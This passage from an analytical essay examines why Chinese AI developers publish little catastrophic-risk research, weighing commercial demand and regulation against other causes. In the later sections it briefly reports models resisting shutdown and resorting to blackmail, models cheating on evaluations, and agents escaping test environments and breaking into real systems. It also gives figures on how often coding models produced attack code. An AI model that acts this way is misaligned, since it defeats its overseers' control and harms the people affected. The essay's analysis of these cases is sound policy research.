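The term on the left is the odds on the two explanations after seeing the evidence. It equals the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true divided by its probability if the second is true. Evidence that is equally probable under both explanations favours neither, however probable it is.

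Suppose each of the four explanations starts with a 25 per cent chance of being the main cause of the gap. The first piece of evidence is that DeepSeek has published no papers on catastrophic risk. The second is a hypothetical case in which a Chinese company catches up with the frontier and soon starts publishing dangerous-capability tests, although its customers, staff and legal duties have hardly changed. The figures below are made up to illustrate the method.

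| Main cause | Starting probability | Chance of no papers at DeepSeek | Probability after this evidence | Chance of the new tests | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand | 25% | 80% | 26% | 10% | 12% |
| Regulation | 25% | 75% | 25% | 10% | 11% |
| Culture and ideas | 25% | 80% | 26% | 15% | 17% |
| Distance from the frontier | 25% | 70% | 23% | 60% | 60% |

DeepSeek's empty record barely changes the odds between the explanations, because it was likely under all four. If commercial demand and distance from the frontier start at even odds, the record moves them to only 1.14 to 1 in favour of commercial demand. The imaginary tests are six times as likely under distance from the frontier, so they shift the odds to about 5 to 1 in favour of distance.

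Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people cannot reliably judge differences in belief smaller than about one decibel. The empty record provides 0.6 decibels, so it is too weak to notice. The new tests provide 7.8 decibels, which is plainly noticeable but well short of the 30 or so (a likelihood ratio of about 1,000) that Fairfield and Charman suggest for decisive evidence.

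They also warn that any such numbers are partly arbitrary. A company interested only in sales might publish dangerous-capability tests quite often, to reassure banks and other large customers. If we raise the assumed chance of this from 10 to 40 per cent, the final odds in favour of distance from the frontier as the explanation fall from about 5:1 to 1.3:1. The calculation shows that the disagreement is about what large customers ask for, and counting more of DeepSeek's papers would not resolve it.

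### Companies that copy one another

Empty records from many companies are stronger evidence if the companies decided independently. If ten Chinese companies had each made its own decision to publish nothing, the ratio of 1.14 would apply ten times, and the odds favoring commercial demand over distance would reach 3.8 to 1. If nine of them had copied the tenth, their records would add nothing, and the odds would stay at 1.14 to 1.

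This is known as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it at an anthropology conference in 1889. He pointed out that several societies might have copied a custom from a single source, in which case a researcher who compares them has only one observation (Gilardi 2012, *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*).

AI developers copy a lot from one another. The Chinese companies built on the preference-tuning method that OpenAI had popularized, and Alibaba's Qwen team developed its own variant of DeepSeek's GRPO. The leading American companies are not independent of one another either, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and brought their research interests with them. The three companies that publish most of the papers therefore provide fewer than three independent pieces of evidence about what makes a company study catastrophic risks.

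Gilardi groups the ways governments influence one another into four types, which also fit companies reasonably well. A developer may learn from a rival's results, or compete by matching a rival's prices or open release to avoid losing customers. It may emulate others because a practice has come to seem normal, as may happen when a whole industry signs a safety pledge. A regulator may also coerce it. Gilardi adds that common pressures can produce similarity without any copying. Chinese developers that follow the national standard build question banks on the same 31 risks, so similar question banks don't show that one company imitated another.

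For most of the explanations, copying reduces the number of useful cases. But the cultural explanation is about how concern over catastrophe spreads, so researchers testing it need to study the copying itself, by tracing who worked with whom, which papers a team read and when its own work changed. A count of companies with and without safety research would miss most of this.

### Causes that act together

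The worked example assumed that one explanation was the main cause. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier endorsed the political scientist Sherry Zaks's argument that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Mill had similarly argued that national prosperity always results from many favourable circumstances at once.

Causes are harder to separate when they interact. Suppose companies publish dangerous-capability research only when their models are near the frontier and their staff also worry about catastrophe. A researcher who compares such a company with a trailing one whose staff are just as worried will conclude that capability is the cause. Another researcher, who compares it with an equally advanced company whose staff are unconcerned, will conclude that beliefs are the cause. Both comparisons are sound, but neither cause produces any research alone, so the research can't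 be divided into a share for each.

Fairfield and Charman rewrite causes that can act together as mutually exclusive hypotheses. From two causes they construct five hypotheses, ranging from "predominantly" one cause, through an equal mixture, to "predominantly" the other. With four causes the list becomes long, and the evidence on Chinese AI companies is too thin to distinguish many mixtures, though it may be enough to distinguish a few important ones.

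The combination of explanations that matters most for the commercial-demand claim is that demand keeps catastrophic-risk research low everywhere, while founders' convictions raise it at a few American companies. Chinese developers can provide evidence only about the effect of demand. Testing the effect of founders' convictions requires following an American company as its sales grow and it faces more competition, to see whether it keeps up its catastrophic-risk research while the same people are in charge.

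## Whether commercial demand explains the pattern

The commercial explanation depends on three premises: customers pay for models that are helpful, reliable and inoffensive; they do not pay to reduce risks that fall mainly on other people or have not yet caused harm; and companies fund the work that somebody pays for. If all three are true, any company that sells AI models should show the Chinese pattern, whichever country it comes from.

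### The argument at its best

Paul Christiano, who helped develop preference tuning at OpenAI, drew the underlying distinction in a 2022 post, "AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications". In a passage that the researcher Stephen Casper quotes, Christiano worries that companies will use alignment methods to train extremely cautious and inoffensive systems, and that people frustrated by them will turn against alignment in general. The commercial argument depends on the same distinction, although Christiano was not making a point about markets. A company can use alignment methods to improve its product without working on the problem he had in mind.

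Casper agreed about the backlash but objected to treating work on existential safety (preventing human extinction or something comparably bad) as separate from near-term uses. Christiano accepted most of this but still wanted to be clear about his own priorities to avoid misleading people. If Casper is right that the two kinds of work overlap, customers unintentionally pay for some protection against catastrophe.

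The premise about risks to other people comes from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction, such as the people downstream of a factory that pollutes a river. The factory spends too little on cleaning up because its customers get cheaper goods while its neighbours get the dirty water. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019, warning that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety.

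A small model shows what follows from this. Suppose a company can buy safety research in steps that cost *c* each, and that *pₙ* is the probability of a catastrophe after *n* steps. The catastrophe would do harm worth *H*, of which the company expects to bear a share λ through lawsuits, lost sales and damage to its own business. A company interested only in profit will pay for step *n* if

$$\lambda H\,(p_{n-1} - p_n) > c$$

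For society as a whole, λ is 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm would be $100 billion, its probability starts at 1 per cent, and each step costs $50 million and halves the remaining probability.

| Step | Reduction in expected harm | Value to a company that bears 15% | Value to a company that bears 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $250 million | $38 million | $13 million |
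| 3 | $125 million | $19 million | $6 million |
| 4 | $63 million | $9 million | $3 million |
| 5 | $31 million | $5 million | $2 million |

Four steps would be best for society, since the fifth costs more than it saves. The company that bears 15 per cent of the harm pays for one step, and the company that bears 5 per cent pays for none. Both underinvest, but only the second does no safety research at all. The externality argument is therefore a good reason to expect too little safety research at companies driven by profit. It predicts none only if we also assume that the company's share of the harm is very small or that the research is poor value for money.

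Publishing the research creates another externality, because rivals can use the results for free, but this is a weak explanation for DeepSeek's silence. DeepSeek published its GRPO algorithm and gave away R1's weights. It evidently benefits from openness, perhaps through recruits, reputation or outsiders' improvements, and a good paper on loss of control could bring some of the same benefits.

### What the companies tell investors about demand

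A company that wants to sell shares has to explain what it thinks customers will buy. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, did so when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax makes language models, a video generator called Hailuo AI and an app for talking to AI companions.

MiniMax listed "Alignment with humans" among the ways models had improved in its overview of the industry, near a passage on longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once). It described alignment as a result of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of preference tuning. This description uses the word in its product sense and does not suggest Christiano's.

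MiniMax also told prospective investors that users and business clients wanted models that combine knowledge from many fields, respond faster and cost less. It said they wanted better privacy, security and data governance, partly to satisfy their own regulators, and systems that remember earlier work and complete tasks by themselves. According to MiniMax, these trends were driving leading companies to invest in alignment and safety features, among other things. Zhipu advertised its GLM-4.5 model's low rate of invented answers.

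All of this supports the premise that customers pay for product alignment. Zhipu gave investors an estimate that institutions accounted for nearly nine-tenths of spending on large language models in China in 2024, so business buyers' concerns matter a lot. But their security requirements mostly protect the buyers themselves. A bank that runs a model on its own servers keeps its customers' records from leaking, but that doesn't stop a stranger from using another copy to plan an attack.

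These are sales documents, so they are better evidence of what the companies think will attract investors than of what buyers would pay for if it were offered. Buyers can hardly ask for dangerous-capability tests if no supplier mentions them.

### Lawsuits, bans and autonomous agents

The premise that nobody pays to reduce large risks is the easiest of the three to dispute, because a company can lose money over harm to people who aren't its customers.

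Lawsuits are the most direct route. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. MiniMax faces a different kind of claim. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in California in 2025, alleging that Hailuo AI copied their characters. MiniMax put its worst-case damages at $75 million, a serious sum for a company whose *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million for that period.

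Cases like these give developers a reason to work on self-harm and copyright. They give much less reason to work on catastrophic risk, because plaintiffs can sue only after the harm has happened and can recover only what the company has. Legal scholars call the second limit the judgment-proof problem. DeepSeek's investors valued it at about $90 billion in the autumn of 2026. If one of its models contributed to $1 trillion of damage, and a court held DeepSeek wholly responsible and sold it at that price, the plaintiffs would recover 9 per cent of their losses. Lawsuits alone therefore could not raise λ above 0.09 in the model above. Unless insurers or legislators step in beforehand, liability gives developers the least incentive to prevent the largest harms.

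A government can act sooner. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds, and later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol model. Any company that expects this to happen again has a commercial reason to measure dangerous capabilities before launch. But that pressure comes from the state's power to close a market, not from customers, who would presumably have kept buying.

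Some customers want fewer safeguards. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A developer that responded only to commercial demand would have agreed.

The best argument that commercial demand could produce more than product alignment comes from agents. In *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), Zhipu (legally Knowledge Atlas Technology) describes plans for models that carry out tasks of more than ten thousand steps over weeks, months or years. It also wants to build groups of thousands of agents that review one another's code and allocate resources without supervision.

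A buyer would need a great deal of confidence in an agent that takes 10,000 steps to finish a task. If every step carries an independent risk *q* of an error that ruins the task, the chance of success is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An error rate of one in 10,000 gives a success rate of 37 per cent, and getting to 90 per cent requires an error rate of about one in 95,000. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can often repair their mistakes, but they have to detect them first. Customers may therefore pay for ways to tell when an agent has drifted from its instructions, or to stop it safely halfway through, and developing these is close to research on loss of control.

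Agent buyers have a limited interest in oversight. They want an agent to follow their instructions, and will pay less to keep it from harming outsiders. In deliberate misuse, the customer is the source of the danger, so demand from agent buyers could plausibly support a lot of work on oversight while giving a company no reason to test whether its model helps people make pathogens. A developer that found a much better way to supervise agents might also keep it secret, since reliability would be its selling point. Anyone counting papers would then miss the work.

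### Who pays for the research

Customers do not cover these companies' costs, so the premise that companies fund what is paid for is not self-evident. MiniMax lost $358 million in the first half of 2026, about three dollars for every dollar of revenue. Its gross profit, before research and most other expenses, was $20.8 million. Investors cover the shortfall. The companies' spending therefore depends on what investors expect customers to want in future and on what else investors are willing to tolerate.

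Zhipu's investors appear to tolerate at least the mention of catastrophic-risk research. In July 2026, six months after its listing, the company sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion, more than six times what it had raised in the listing. It plans to spend 55 per cent of the net proceeds on research and development. One of the four areas in which it seeks breakthroughs is "rigorous safety governance", which covers mechanistic interpretability and super-alignment, researchers' term for controlling systems more capable than people. Zhipu also plans to hire more specialists in AI safety alignment, which it describes as still at the frontier of global research.

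Zhipu listed no forward-looking safety research in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's April survey, but by July it was promising some to its shareholders. This counts against a strong version of the argument that commercial demand produces only product alignment, because stock-market investors are about as commercial an audience as a company can have.

But Zhipu set no sum aside for the work. The research budget also has to pay for computing power, repay loans taken out to secure it, and fund the three other areas. One of these is "self-evolving" AI that trains other models and rewrites its own code, which would increase the need for safety research. Even 1 per cent of the research budget, about HK$170 million ($22 million), would pay for a substantial safety team.

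The wording suggests that Zhipu may also have included the paragraph on super-alignment partly to answer a question that institutional investors ask every company. Zhipu says the new safety staff will improve its "corporate ESG management" (its handling of environmental, social and governance matters). The Hong Kong exchange has a reporting code for these matters, and the first ESG report from Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026) lists science and technology ethics among its topics, along with information security and customer service. Zhipu expects to have spent all the money by the end of 2027. If it has published no interpretability research by then, the paragraph will look as if it was written to satisfy investors.

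### xAI, Mistral and Meta

If commercial demand is enough to explain a shortage of catastrophic-risk research, companies outside China should show the same shortage. xAI and Mistral do, with no papers in the Institute's count, and Meta does to a lesser extent, with nine.

The youth of xAI and Mistral doesn't adequately explain why they lag in publishing papers. Both were founded in 2023, but Anthropic published seven papers that year, when it was two years old. The two companies also lag in other ways. The reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and complained that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismissed them. Mistral and DeepSeek both failed on Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks.

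None of these companies developed under Chinese content rules or in Chinese intellectual circles. Those influences may still have mattered in China, but these companies' records show that a company can neglect catastrophic-risk research without them. If publishing no papers on catastrophic risk is normal for a company that sells AI models, DeepSeek's record needs no special explanation, and the question is why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish so much.

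xAI is a less convenient example than it first appears. Elon Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and those fears were part of his reason for co-founding OpenAI. He can't stand in for a founder who never encountered the idea. One could take xAI's lack of papers as strong evidence for the commercial explanation, since even a founder who talks about catastrophe did not produce research on it while his company was trying to catch up with its rivals. The Institute's finding that xAI's reassuring public messages diverge from its commercial conduct fits this reading. But Musk may simply have other priorities, or think that building a competing model is itself the best protection, and neither would have much to do with customers.

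xAI has also done some catastrophic-risk work. It has published a safety framework and tests for some dangerous capabilities, and got a D- for Risk Assessment where the three Chinese companies got an F. The reviewers found large holes in the tests, such as the lack of any data on automated AI research, and no procedure that connects a failed test to a decision about release. The Institute links the newer frameworks from xAI, Meta and the three leaders to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. If the law explains the framework, xAI's behaviour looks much like that of a company that does what it must in order to keep selling.

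Meta fits the commercial explanation least well of the three. It earns most of its money from advertising and did not grow out of the AI safety movement. Its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz became a leading funder of AI safety work only after he left the company. Yet Meta has published several papers, pays outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to catastrophic harm, and includes loss of control in its safety framework. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the Institute's last two editions. Meta can afford research that its AI customers do not pay for, and it has long run a large laboratory that publishes on many subjects. A profitable company with many researchers may produce some safety papers because some of them want to write them. Alibaba, the only one of the three Chinese companies with any papers in the count, also has a large, profitable business.

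### DeepSeek before and after outside money

DeepSeek was hardly a commercial company for most of its history, though people often cite it as evidence for the commercial-demand claim. It long followed the principles of "no fundraising, no IPO, and no commercialization", according to Sun (2026). Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid its costs, and no outside shareholder could press for revenue.

The claim concerns developers moved only by what customers pay for, so it largely didn't apply to DeepSeek until 2026. Because Liang didn't depend on customers, he could have funded research on loss of control, but he funded cheaper training methods and better reasoning instead. Pressure from paying customers therefore can't explain why DeepSeek didn't study catastrophic risk in those years.

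DeepSeek also did not need commercial pressure to do product alignment. It rewrote R1's reasoning to make it more pleasant to read, and called the motive product-driven, while it was supposedly avoiding commercialization. A laboratory that wants millions of people to use its model will try to please them even if they pay little. Defining "demand" to include the wish for users, prestige and a lead over rivals would preserve the commercial explanation, but the explanation would then cover nearly every motive an AI company might have, and nothing DeepSeek did could count against it.

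According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, there was talk in April 2026 of DeepSeek raising at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. By June, when the first round closed, investors valued the company at more than $50 billion. Liang, who had owned nearly 90 per cent of DeepSeek, kept control. Most outsiders had to invest through a partnership that he manages and keep their stakes for five years. Only the state AI fund, which invested around $150 million directly, received voting rights.

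The second funding round began within weeks and almost failed. DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan when comments attributed to Liang, about China's lag behind the United States and its reliance on Nvidia chips, spread online. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that he suspended the deal partly out of frustration at the leak. After talks resumed, the company raised its target to 50 billion yuan and then 80 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, and took in more than 100 billion.

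Company records made public in November show 31 new backers. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that they include Tencent and CATL, which each invested 10 billion yuan, and the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) also names the social network Xiaohongshu and several investment firms. The backers' joint vehicle holds about 17 per cent of DeepSeek, again without voting rights. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies.

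Formally, Liang can still ignore his investors. His managers told them that ground-breaking research would come before short-term commercialization, and he has promised to keep pursuing AGI and releasing open models. But some investors have urged DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, and the company has been strengthening its teams for agents, which could bring in revenue. A stock-market listing would probably add to the pressure.

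DeepSeek's low prices also put pressure on its competitors. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell after it released V4.1-Flash in September. The Straits Times mentions a widely shared chart of a "DeepSeek death zone", where companies that can offer neither better performance nor lower prices will struggle to survive. A company in that position has little money for safety research that neither customers nor investors ask for. Price competition from DeepSeek may therefore have affected its rivals' safety budgets more than customer demand affected DeepSeek's.

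### Insufficient demand and harmful demand

People who cite the Chinese companies often conflate two conclusions. One is that commercial demand is not enough to produce much catastrophic-risk research. The other is that demand causes the lack of it, so the same companies would do more of this research if demand were weaker.

There is fairly good evidence that commercial demand is not sufficient to produce this research. Alibaba, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral all have paying customers, but together they had only four papers in the Institute's count. The conclusion would be in doubt if a company with no safety-minded founders and no legal pressure began to publish a lot of this research because buyers asked for it. That had not happened by December 2026, but customers for AI agents might make it happen, and Z.ai would be a good place to look for it.

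Showing that commercial demand caused the pattern requires evidence that a company moved people, computing power or money from catastrophic-risk research to its products. The best-known case is that of OpenAI, an American company. In 2023, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very advanced AI, and in 2024 it disbanded the team. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. No comparable account has emerged from the four Chinese companies. Such a shift would be hard to find at DeepSeek or Z.ai in any case, because neither had a published research programme on catastrophic risk to take resources from.

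For the same reason, DeepSeek's turn towards revenue cannot show whether commercial pressure reduces this research. Its count of papers was already zero, so it cannot fall. Only an increase would be informative, as evidence against the idea that demand prevents the research.

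## Whether regulation explains the pattern

Before a Chinese company launches a public chatbot, it has to test the model for forbidden and faulty content, but not for the risk that people could lose control of it. The simplest regulatory explanation of the gap is that developers do the safety work the state checks and skip the rest. Regulation could produce this pattern in three ways.

Companies could be doing content compliance because the rules don't let them launch without it. Compliance could also take up staff and attention that would otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk. Or companies could be waiting for the state to say which risks matter, and doing nothing about the others until it does.

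Regulation almost certainly explains why Chinese companies work on content compliance. DeepSeek's safety labels for R1 had to satisfy the rules, and Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than American ones. But the rules don't by themselves explain why other safety research is missing, because a company required to test for subversion can also test whether its model could help make a biological weapon. If regulation does explain the missing research, it must be because compliance takes up resources the research would need, or because companies are waiting for regulators to require it.

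### What the safety index blames on regulation

In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute said that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek each "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". This seems to mean that the companies earned what credit they got by doing what the law requires, though it could also mean that Chinese rules held their grades down. Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had all published no safety framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for Safety Frameworks and Mistral got an F. The Institute had given its reviewers a summary of Chinese laws, standards and draft rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies by Western habits of self-regulation and public documentation.

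DeepSeek also got an F for Safety Frameworks, although it works under the same national laws as Z.ai and Alibaba. Chinese regulation therefore doesn't explain the differences between the three companies.

The Institute also told all three companies that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. That may be a fair description of their public position, but it doesn't show that they would study catastrophic risk if officials asked them to, since a company with no interest in the subject would also find it convenient to defer.

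Officials leave much to the companies. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She said the system depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter. If companies are waiting for guidance while officials rely on researchers' ethics, each side expects the other to act first.

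### Does compliance crowd out other work?

None of the four companies appears to have published what it spends on content compliance, but the national standard allows a rough estimate of the minimum work required. A company must write at least 3,000 test questions. Someone must then check about 5,600 items: 1,000 answers to the main question bank, 600 answers to the two refusal banks and 4,000 pieces of training data. If each question takes ten minutes to write and each item two minutes to check, the total is about 690 hours, or four months' work for one person.

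The real cost is higher, because the estimate leaves out filtering the training data, labelling examples, retraining the model and monitoring the live service. But a company that can raise as much money as DeepSeek did in 2026 can pay for all this and a safety research team.

The two kinds of work also need partly different people. An annotator who knows which accounts of Chinese history are acceptable could not easily move to interpretability research. Where the skills overlap, compliance work might even help safety work, since a tester who is good at disguising political questions can probably disguise questions about weapons too.

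Compliance more plausibly crowds out work on catastrophic risk by taking up managers' attention than by using up money. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, reports in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its report on AI safety governance, that large companies usually assign AI safety to one business department, which then struggles to coordinate engineers, lawyers and IT staff elsewhere in the group. If that department spends most of its time on regulatory filings and content filters, there may be nobody with enough authority to raise catastrophic risk.

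If Chinese content rules crowd out research, they should affect Alibaba most, because it is by far the largest of the three Chinese companies in the index. Yet Alibaba is the only one of the three with any papers in the Institute's count. Crowding out may have reduced research at some Chinese companies, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and xAI and Mistral published no papers even though they had no Chinese content rules to satisfy.

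### What officials have said about loss of control

If companies are waiting for the state, it matters what the state has told them. TC260, the committee responsible for the content standards, raised loss of control in September 2024 in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists principles, risks and recommended measures. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that future AI will acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

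Framework 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes two technical changes, a finer classification of risks and a system for grading them.

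TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This version gives much more space to AI agents and robots. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in Korea's OhmyNews, describes an appendix that recommends giving every agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and having a person approve high-risk operations. The framework also discusses models that cheated on evaluations and refused to shut down.

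But Framework 3.0 covers many risks besides catastrophe, including illegal information that threatens the state's ideology and supply chain disruption caused by other countries' export controls. A company could therefore follow many of the recommendations without doing any catastrophic-risk research.

None of the framework's three versions is binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that Framework 2.0 might preview future standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), similarly expected that regulators might use Framework 3.0 as a benchmark when supervising AI products. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the Cyberspace Administration has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative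 AI, and instead maintains its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

Most of the later measures have the same limitation.

| Measure | Date | Relevance to catastrophic risk | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Loss of control, with agents added in 3.0 | No |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | February 2026 | Deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse | No, companies register for testing |
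| Government policy on AI agents | May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" of agents | It places duties on developers, but in general terms |
| National standard on agent safety | Still in drafting in September 2026 | Safety of agents | Yes, once it is in force |

The May policy, issued by the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. This is relevant to loss of control, but a requirement to "improve" is much harder to enforce than a rule that a model must refuse 95 per cent of a set of questions.

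TC260 could turn such aims into tests. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety (WG9) under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI. The priorities TC260 published a few days later were closer to existing products. They included agent safety, safety guardrails, data protection and services that imitate people, but did not name loss of control. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that by May, WG9 was discussing 16 proposed national standards with more than 200 organizations.

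### CAICT's ranking of the risks

CAICT has been more explicit than TC260 about which risks are less urgent. In a November 2025 report, it proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority" because it considered the risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because they are likely and the technology already exists, even though CAICT rated the harm as fairly low.

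The ranking is defensible for an agency deciding what to inspect next year, but it is a poor guide to research. Immature technology is presumably one reason loss of control is unlikely soon, so counting maturity and likelihood separately may lower the risk's rank twice for the same reason. Research on controlling a system also takes years, so a company that waits until the danger is likely may finish too late.

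CAICT's tests changed in a similar way. The first version of its benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In 2025, CAICT published results only on invented answers and the security of coding models. A developer that looked to CAICT for guidance that year would have worked on two problems that paying customers already complain about.

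Benchmark 2.0, from February 2026, added a "frontier safety" category for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

Ignorance doesn't explain the low priority. CAICT's governance report describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. It recommends testing models for deception, but all its examples of how to do this come from Western companies or research groups.

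The ranking also stayed the same after the new benchmark appeared. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) named criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It said that catastrophic risks "warrant forward-looking assessment" because researchers do not yet understand what could trigger them. Staff from CAICT and Alibaba Cloud contributed to the report, which does not represent the position of any institution. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the report does recommend testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance. If Chinese regulators made such tests a condition of filing, DeepSeek would have to do more than any current rule requires.

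### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT's most relevant published test concerned cyberattacks. In 2025 CAICT evaluated 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. The testers looked at malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. The tasks were writing code from a description, rewriting existing code, and describing code in words.

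CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. The models did worst when asked to write code. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could have done real harm without changes, according to AI Safety in China. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

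This comes closer to a dangerous-capability test than anything the Future of Life Institute found at DeepSeek or Alibaba, because CAICT checked both whether the model refused and whether the code it wrote worked. The figures don't show how much the models helped, since some users might have found working attack code online anyway. The overall ratings also combine misuse with ordinary programming faults, so a dangerous model that writes good code could get the same "medium" rating as a safe one that writes bad code.

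ChinAI notes that CAICT published most of its results anonymously. Customers therefore can't tell which high-risk models to avoid, and the developers of those models face no public embarrassment. The results are still useful information about the danger, but they put little outside pressure on any one company.

The test offers some support for the waiting explanation. CAICT, a state-affiliated institute, tested three developers' models for a danger on which two of the developers had published no tests. Companies may reasonably see this as a division of labour in which they build the models and the state checks them. If so, a count of company papers understates how much of this testing happens in China. But CAICT did not test for biological weapons or loss of control in 2025, which leaves gaps in that arrangement. Its November report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

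### Did companies move when officials did?

Official recognition of loss of control as a risk was evidently not enough to make the companies respond. By June 2026, 21 months after Framework 1.0 named the risk, none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a safety framework, and their output of safety papers had hardly changed.

A supporter of the waiting explanation could reply that companies paid attention to the whole message. Officials had mentioned loss of control but attached no tests to it, and CAICT had given it a fairly low priority, so a company waiting for instructions would have concluded that it could keep waiting. This reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to disprove, because a supporter can always say that the signal was not yet clear enough.

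The autumn of 2026 is a better test of the explanation, because the signals became much stronger. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Framework 3.0 came out two weeks later. The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported.

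Companies then took several new steps. ByteDance had a new safety department by mid-October, according to headlines in the newsletter AI Safety in China. Moonshot limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro later that month, and Z.ai published its overdue safety framework in November. Framework 3.0 required none of these steps, but their timing fits the idea that companies take their lead from the state.

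But officials and companies may have been reacting to the same events. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past the controls of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Even without a government framework, Moonshot had reason to think its next model might cause trouble. Z.ai also began its staged release of GLM-5.3 before Framework 3.0 appeared. The public dates can't settle the order of events, but internal documents showing when each company began its work could.

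### What Western laws have produced

Companies in the United States and Europe face different legal demands. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and companies can show they meet those duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached.

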